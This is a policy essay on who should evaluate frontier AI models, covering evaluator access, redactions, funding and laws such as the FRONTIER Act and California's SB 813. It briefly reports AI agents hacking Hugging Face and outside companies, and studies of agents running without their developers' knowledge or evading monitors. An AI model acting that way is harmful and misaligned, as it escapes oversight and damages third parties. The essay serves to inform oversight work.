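These commitments bind the evaluator, not the developer. SecureBio could tell the public that it had received only four of the recommended 20 days, but AEF-1 gave it no way to obtain the rest. It could have refused the job, but then the public would have had no SecureBio assessment of Astra before release. The disclosure still helps, because readers who know about the shortened time will put less trust in a result that shows no problems.

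### What evaluators leave out

METR has described in unusual detail how the need for access affects its own reports. In February and March 2026 it studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report on the industry, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier agreements.

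METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the companies kept other forms of control. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without public notice. Companies could also remove private information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging removals, partly to protect its working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

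An evaluator with no relationships to protect might also drop a claim it could not defend. Leaving out comparisons between companies harms the public more, since a regulator may want to know which company is the least careful. Companies' right to withdraw silently creates the same problem as New York's unpublished hiring audits, because outsiders cannot tell whether another company started and then withdrew after seeing its results. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

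METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still criticised it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too coarse. Anthropic gave METR even deeper access a few months later. One example cannot show how much criticism evaluators hold back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

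With its deeper access, METR spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that they were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR concedes that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

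Anthropic does not deny this. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risk that worries METR. Outsiders can't easily separate the commercial motive from the safety motive, because the same details would both help a competitor and increase the danger.

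Anthropic had the power to block unwelcome conclusions but allowed at least one. METR also reported that the company's public risk report from August understated how much its progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But neither readers nor courts can recalculate METR's estimate. A regulator with the power to demand documents could check METR's work against the missing evidence without publishing it, which would protect the trade secrets.

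### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need a company's employees to explain what its records mean. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records after its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

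The three disputed the company's reasons in public posts, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

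OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had each broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which the company's research leaders said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups. METR declined to comment.

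Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and both accounts could be true. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI's rules forbade him to share, the company could accurately call it a breach of policy, and he could accurately say that he lost his job over his contact with METR. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether he could have known he was breaking it.

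The dismissals may affect evaluations whichever side is right. Wang warned that employees would hesitate to work closely with outside safety groups. An engineer who doesn't know how much she may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn which records to ask for. Written rules on what staff may share with a named evaluator would reduce that uncertainty and also protect a company's secrets.

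### Whether legal compulsion helps

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down an offer of five days to test a model loses the work, and the developer can still release the model. Kokotajlo therefore wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

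Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT, the civil liberties group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes inside the company, he said. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Bauer-Kahan replies that companies may also test voluntarily just for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

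Gujarat's old audit system supports CDT's warning. Audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity for failing to submit one. About 30% of the factories in the trial still submitted no report in its first year, though some were probably exempt, and many of the others bought cheap, inaccurate reports. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Requiring audits created demand for reports but gave honest auditors no advantage over lenient ones.

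The factories under the new rules had the same legal duty, and their auditors reported far more accurately. A duty can therefore help if it also sets the terms that a company would otherwise use to its advantage. Suppose three organisations can test a model for biological risks. Two insist on 20 business days, and the third will accept five. If the law requires only "an outside evaluation", the developer can hire the third and comply. If the law requires 20 days, the third can no longer win the job by accepting less time, and the other two can insist on 20 days without losing work.

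Developers can also treat a legal minimum as a maximum. The developer in this example might allow exactly 20 days, provide only the version with safety filters, and tell its staff to answer only the required questions. METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, so a willing company can offer far more than 20 days. If a legal minimum led such companies to offer less, the public might gain many ordinary evaluations but lose some of the most informative ones. Nobody has yet compared compulsory and voluntary evaluations of advanced AI, so the size of that risk is unknown. Voluntary evaluation does not ensure deep cooperation either, since OpenAI gave SecureBio four days when no law required it to provide any.

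In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a nonbinding letter asking companies to go well beyond a minimum by giving evaluators full control over what they write and the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluation groups, which would make it harder for one group's leniency or caution to hide a problem.

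### How far the Gujarat result carries over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several ways, the first being the number of experts. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the sample, and more auditors wanted to work under the new rules than the researchers could use. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and each can do only some kinds of test. If only three can test for biological risks, and one runs the evaluation while another checks it, only one is left to settle any dispute.

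Random assignment would still help in such a small field, because a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by choosing another. It would do less to address personal ties. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The engineering colleges that did Gujarat's back-checks never audited those factories, so they had no business there to protect. AI has few equivalent institutions, although government institutes and universities could fill some of the gap.

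Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's abilities. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings usually meant the auditor had done something wrong. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results. Suppose one spends two weeks building tools for a model, which then completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and a back-checker using simple prompts gets 10% with the same model. The first result is closer to the model's full ability. If the evaluator's pay depended on matching the back-check, she would lose money for doing better work and would learn to use simple prompts next time.

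Back-checkers in AI should therefore start by checking only whether the evaluator ran the tests as described and reported the scores correctly. They could rerun a sample of tests with the same tools on a saved copy of the same model. This is easier than rechecking a factory's emissions, which can change between visits, because a saved model stays the same. Evaluators could earn a bonus for accurate reporting without losing money over disagreements about what the scores mean. A separate panel could review those disagreements, but it would need the unredacted evidence.

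The Gujarat trial may also overstate how much better incentives would change what AI evaluators report. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported pollution levels that were plainly false, and some had probably never taken measurements. The known problems in AI evaluation, such as short tests, missing evidence and unflattering claims that evaluators decide not to make, are milder. Fixing the incentives might therefore reveal less hidden danger than it did in Gujarat, where the share of factories over the particulate limit was eight times what auditors had reported.

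Gujarat's dirtiest factories also risked penalties, whereas few laws require an AI developer to act on a bad evaluation result. Paying evaluators from a central fund and checking their work might therefore improve the reports without making any model safer.

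## Who should do the evaluating: public bodies, licensed firms or embedded assessors

The Gujarat trial made audits more accurate partly by changing who chose the auditor and who paid. A government that sets up AI evaluation has to decide both, as well as the terms of evaluators' access, who sees their results and who can act on them. The table compares five arrangements on these points. Two of the five are only proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed private evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a testing body funded by AI companies.

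| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Basis of access | Who sees the full results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute without legal powers (Britain, US) | The institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | The institute and the developer | The developer |
| Regulator with its own evaluators (EU AI Office) | The office | Taxpayers | Law | The office | The office, through orders and fines |
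| Licensed private verifier (FRONTIER Act) | The verifier, under a plan the government approves | The developer | Law | The verifier, the developer and the government | The developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| Industry-funded body (Hassabis's proposal) | The body | AI companies | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided | Undecided |
| Embedded assessor (Accenture at Anthropic) | Depends on the contract | The developer | Contract | Depends on the contract | The developer |

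### Public evaluators

A public evaluator does not depend on developers for revenue, and its government can show it classified weapons information that few private firms could see. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched with £100 million in 2023. It has no power to punish anyone, so engineers may discuss a failure they only half understand more freely with its staff than with a regulator. But developers can also ignore its findings, or stop sharing their models after a critical report.

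The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the same weakness and a less secure position. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. An administration can therefore reorganise or redirect it without asking legislators. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Its sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

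Funding on that scale would give evaluators some independence, because investigations have become expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A budget of $100 million would cover the computing for 250 such investigations, but no staff. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If related models tend to miss the same things, such a model could overlook evidence that a different one would catch. An evaluator with its own budget could pay for a competitor's model and compare the results.

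New York shows that funding alone does not give public evaluators access to AI models. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state-run testing programme at Binghamton University, which will draw on more than 80 scientists and the state's shared computing centre. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the programme's backing at $55 million in donations and capital. But the programme can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Its scientists can test a chatbot that anyone can use, but they have no right to examine a model before release or one that a company uses only internally. They may be more useful in helping the state's new AI office review companies' safety frameworks, their other task. Schwab had doubted that the office had the expertise to do this alone.

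The EU AI Office has the legal access that New York lacks, and fines back that access. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations, so the office does not have to employ a specialist in every type of risk. A scientific panel can alert the office to models that deserve attention. This is the only arrangement already operating in which an evaluator's finding can lead directly to a legal order.

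But legal powers give companies reason to be guarded. An engineer who would talk openly to the British institute may call a lawyer before answering the AI Office. Legal powers also help only when officials know what to ask for and have enough skilled staff to understand the answer.

### Private regulators with a public licence

A government short of experts could require companies to hire private regulators, an approach Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every covered company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would write detailed requirements for its clients as well as check that they complied. The government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients caused too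 much harm. Competition would give private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods.

The idea works best where harm is common enough to count. Suppose a government allows self-driving cars one serious injury per ten million miles, and the clients of one private regulator drive a billion miles a year (these figures are invented). Their limit would be 100 serious injuries a year. Bad luck would be very unlikely to explain 150, so the government could act without understanding the regulator's methods.

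AI catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge a private regulator by whether one happens. Suppose the government accepts a risk of one in 1,000 per model per year, and a private regulator oversees ten models. If the regulator is so lenient that the true risk is ten times the limit, the chance of a catastrophe among its clients is still only about 10% a year, and it would have a 60% chance of going five years without one. The government therefore has to judge the regulator's methods, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

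Companies may also shop for the most lenient licensed firm, as bond issuers shopped for favourable credit ratings. The threat of losing a licence is meant to deter leniency, but it is weak if officials cannot tell which firms are lenient. It is weaker still if only three firms can do the work and closing one would leave its clients with nobody to hire.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would apply a version of this idea to the most advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January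 2027, although members could reintroduce it.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish reports on its models and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether it had followed that framework. If its spending was at least $10 billion and its revenue was above $5 billion, it would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

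The yearly auditor would check whether a company had kept its promises, while the IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. Schwab wanted New York's law to require a review like the IVO's.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO would apply for a licence by submitting a plan that named its tests, metrics and methods. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete. Fathom, Freedman's nonprofit, supports the bill because it would not fix one testing method in statute. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

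The bill would also let IVOs see unredacted records at any time, which SecureBio could not do when OpenAI cut its testing to four days. An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

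However, the bill is vague about the main thing an IVO would assess. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple expected-value calculation, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. If one IVO estimates 1% and the other 10%, the first would pass the model and the second would fail it, and no existing test could show which estimate is right.

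Even with better forecasts, someone would have to judge how much risk the benefits justify. By the same calculation, benefits of $500 billion would justify a catastrophe risk of just under 50%, which few legislators would defend in public. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, private firms would decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product.

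The licensing rules could also distort what IVOs report. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs good reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable one, and an official reading a report with 200 warnings would not know which five matter. The developer would also choose and pay its IVO, which creates pressure towards leniency. Nobody has tried combining these incentives, so it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

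The law's coverage could shrink over time because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold for computing power but not lower it. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and that a better method halves the figure. A new model with the same abilities would take 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and fall outside the law. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting thresholds, but doesn't allow the computing threshold to be lowered in response.

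The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, verification or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027. Under the bill, federal audits could replace these state audits before anyone has learned much from them.

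### California's laws on evaluators

California has begun to regulate evaluators without yet requiring AI developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026. One of them, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), including expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the results. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

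The bill began much closer to a regulatory market. In an early version, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That protection would have encouraged developers to get certified, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. It would also have given a passing result more legal weight than current tests justify.

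Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. This fits the science better, although it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

The other law, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

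Legislators weakened one safeguard in the final version. The earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job with a client while they are taking part in its audit. It also has a general ban on relationships that would impair their independence, but an auditor could apparently still apply for a job with a client within days of finishing a favourable report on it.

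On 18 September, after revelations that AI agents had hacked outside companies, Newsom brought forward the agency's deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the one for the registry from January 2029 to December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on stronger measures, including requiring all large developers to have IVOs on site for regular audits and requiring IVOs to verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file under SB 53.

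The agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require large developers to undergo independent testing. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for regulatory markets, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In an emergency, state officials could order an immediate shutdown, subject to later court review.

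The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning them would bring California closer to the Gujarat reforms than the FRONTIER Act would, because a developer could not replace an IVO it disliked.

The report also proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on audit fees, which could discourage thorough evaluation. With a hypothetical 10% surcharge, a developer would pay an extra $100,000 on a $1 million audit but only $20,000 on a superficial $200,000 audit. A levy on revenue or computing power could raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

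The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. They predict that a system of accredited auditors will make other harms easier to evaluate later. Critics of evaluation could reply that the state is building expertise around the harms evaluators already study. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December. The FRONTIER Act would block much of the plan if Congress passed it.

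### How far an auditor takes the company's word

The public can learn from a licence who may audit a company, but not how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this thoroughness. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

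Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it uses three models internally. An auditor working at a low level might test those three and state that the list came from the company. At a higher level, the auditor might check the list against records of computing power and staff interviews, and discover a fourth. Both reports could be honest, but if neither audit found a fourth model, only the higher-level one would be evidence that none existed.

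Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it for advanced AI in general. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, which gives evaluators more access to private information and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so a law that required them today would be onerous because nobody could comply with it.

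They also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. If a company changes a model's safety filters a week after an audit, a favourable report on the old filters should no longer count. Auditors would occasionally study slow-changing matters in depth, such as how a company makes decisions, and automatically monitor things that change daily. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the scheme covers harms such as addiction to AI as well as misuse, errors and theft.

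The scheme depends on a supply of good auditors that does not yet exist. An assessment can require knowledge of privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to CDT guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio. Few organisations have all this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in groups or hire subcontractors. They fear that auditing could grow too quickly and become a box-ticking exercise. To prevent this, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

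They are less certain about how auditors should be paid. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. Several of the paper's many authors work for evaluators that could gain business from the scheme, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That does not make the levels less useful, but it is a reason for someone else to decide which level the law should require.

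### A body that the industry funds

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry, regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis proposed a similar body for advanced AI on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes both plans and the problems they leave unresolved.

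Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary until the process had been shown to work, and would then become a condition of release in the United States. Thirty days is just over 20 business days, the time testers often need according to the AEF-1 conditions. A single body would also see every leading developer's models and could compare them under the same conditions. METR avoided such comparisons in its report on four companies. The companies could also pay for staff and equipment that a government agency might struggle to afford.

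The companies could control the body through its budget. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that public members can acquire interests that diverge from the public's priorities. Large developers might also favour tests that they already pass and that a new competitor would find expensive, and Hassabis runs one of the companies that could benefit.

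Nguyen and colleagues would protect evaluators' independence through rules on funding instead of relying on the board. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results comparable, but would not fund the people who define "safe" and "tested". Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute security expertise and CDT its knowledge of civil rights. Each company would commit funding and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

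Unlike FINRA, a central body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. If officials classified too much, the public would learn little from the tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance to publish ratings, share confidential findings with the developer and limit classified details to cleared officials.

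They also advise the body to certify a company's processes and monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. This suits the current state of testing, but it makes the body's work harder to explain to buyers, who might think a certificate means the product is safe. The White House has since tried a looser approach in the September accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and no common body compares the results.

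### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works within the developer, with access similar to an employee's. The assessor can examine models used only inside the company, watch a decision as it happens, and learn which records exist before asking for them. An outside tester who receives a finished model for a few days can do none of this. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and obtained evidence that no public test could have supplied.

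Access can come with a conflict of interest, as in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's AI to other companies. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from evaluating a client and $200 million from its other business with that client (both figures are invented). If a harsh report had a 5% chance of ending the other business, the expected loss would be $10 million, twice the evaluation fee. SB 813's ban on payment that depends on results would not remove the incentive to soften the report, because the client could pay the evaluation fee in full and cancel the other contract.

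A wider conflict-of-interest rule could reduce the supply of evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor for its yearly compliance audit if either had a financial interest in the other. If a sales partnership counted as such an interest, the rule would exclude some of the biggest consulting firms, which have the staff to do this work but also sell AI services. Legislators would have to decide whether the gain in independence was worth having fewer evaluators.

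Personal ties are harder to regulate. Someone who works beside a company's engineers every day may come to see the company's problems as they do. Von Knebel calls this cultural capture. Rotating assessors would limit it, but each new assessor would need time to learn how the company works. If embedded assessors had to send unredacted reports to a regulator, someone less close to the company could check their judgement.

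Pooled funding could weaken assessors' financial tie to the company while keeping them inside it. Anthropic supports Siegel-Singh's idea of having companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would accredit and fund evaluators.

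If five developers each put $10 million a year into a voluntary evaluation fund, any one of them could cut the fund's income by a fifth by leaving after a harsh report, and evaluators would know this when they wrote the report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but a developer that chose its own evaluator could still drop a critical one. The fund would therefore also need the power to assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

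### Which evaluator for which test

A government can use different arrangements for different dangers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide who should build each test. It compares four options, which are the government, the government working with contractors, an outside organisation funded by a grant, and the AI company itself. A two-step process applies nine criteria to identify who is capable of building the test and who is suitable.

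A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified information, so most universities and private evaluators cannot build it. A government laboratory can, and it has no product to protect. If the laboratory lacks people who know how to get the best performance from a model, it can bring in contractors with security clearance. For a test of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, the developer has the most relevant conversations, but it has a commercial interest in a good result. A university team with clinical experience might be more suitable if a grant paid for its work and the developer had to supply the data.

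Building a test and running it can be separate jobs, though Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is sometimes blurred. A developer that builds its own test can train a model to pass it, even without meaning to. A government could instead build the test, keep the questions secret and let a licensed firm run it. The firm would need to know how to use the test properly, but not have the weapons knowledge to write it. California's November report divides the work differently, with the state writing the standards and IVOs designing the procedures. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would propose its own tests and then run them, so the government would need enough expertise to recognise a weak plan.

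Choosing an evaluator is hardest when the only capable organisation is unsuitable. For example, a developer may be the only organisation that understands its internal monitoring system well enough to write a realistic test of whether a model can evade it. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend measures that could widen the choice of evaluators over time, such as public testing tools, accreditation and help connecting outside evaluators with companies. Until those measures work, the developer could write the first version of the test, and an embedded assessor could review it and add cases that the developer has not seen.

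## How to divide the work, from a named harm to a revised rule

An evaluator may have the skill and independence to run a test but lack the authority to decide how much harm the law should allow. One workable approach is to assign each such decision to people who can be held accountable for it, and have them make it before testing starts.

| Task | Who does it | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
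| Name the harm and the tolerable risk | Legislators | What the law limits, how often it may happen, and who bears the doubt if a test is inconclusive |
| Say what can be measured | Evaluators | The available tests, their margins of error and their costs |
| Fix the test, the access and the consequence | The regulator | The procedure, what the developer must provide, and what follows from each result |
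| Act on the result | The regulator or a court | A decision with reasons, by a deadline |
| Review the test | The regulator and evaluators, reporting to legislators | Whether the test still predicts real behaviour, by a set date |

Legislators may have to rethink a limit once they learn what it takes to check it. If they want fewer than one harmful reply in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Legislators should hear that before they vote. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that AI researchers work out together which evaluations are sound and independently estimate their costs. Where researchers cannot agree, as with biosecurity tests, policymakers would at least learn that no accepted test exists.

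Developers now do much of what the table assigns to legislators. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk managers in established fields state how much risk is acceptable, based on how likely and how severe the harm is. AI developers more often set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill but do not define how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators on how much risk to accept.

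### A chatbot law with a 1% limit

Suppose a law says that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's replies to users in crisis may encourage self-harm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each of them received one reply, the law would allow almost 12,000 harmful replies a week. A stricter limit might prevent some of these, but it might also lead developers to build chatbots that refuse to talk to anyone in distress, including people they could have helped. Legislators have to weigh these two effects, which evaluators can estimate.

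Evaluators then run 2,000 simulated conversations and count a conversation as failed if any reply encourages self-harm. Twelve fail, a rate of 0.6%. Another 2,000 conversations would probably give a slightly different count, so the evaluators also calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, which works well for rare events. Its two ends are

[p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)] ÷ (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n),

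where p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.006 and n = 2,000, the interval runs from about 0.34% to 1.05%.

The chatbot passes comfortably if the law means that the observed rate must be below 1%, but fails if it means that the upper end of the interval must be below 1%. With 11 failures instead of 12, it would have passed either way. Two evaluators could do the same calculations correctly and reach opposite verdicts, so the law is vague even though it contains a number.

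On the first reading, a chatbot can fail up to 19 of the 2,000 conversations and still pass, but on the second it can fail only 11. The table shows how often chatbots with different true failure rates would pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing on the observed rate | Chance of passing on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% | 70% |
| 0.8% | 81% | 13% |
| 1.2% | 18% | Under 1% |

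If the law uses the observed rate, a chatbot that breaks the limit with a true rate of 1.2% has an 18% chance of passing. If the law uses the upper bound, a chatbot that complies with a true rate of 0.8% has an 87% chance of failing. Statistics can be used to calculate these chances, but not to decide which mistake is worse. A legislator who cares most about users in crisis would choose the upper bound, and one who worries about losing a helpful product might choose the observed rate.

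More testing eases the trade-off. With 20,000 conversations, the chatbot with a true rate of 0.8% would pass on the upper bound about 84% of the time, so using the upper bound gives the developer of a good product a reason to pay for a larger test. If the rule uses the observed rate instead, the developer of a bad product has a reason to prefer a small test, which the product is more likely to pass by chance.

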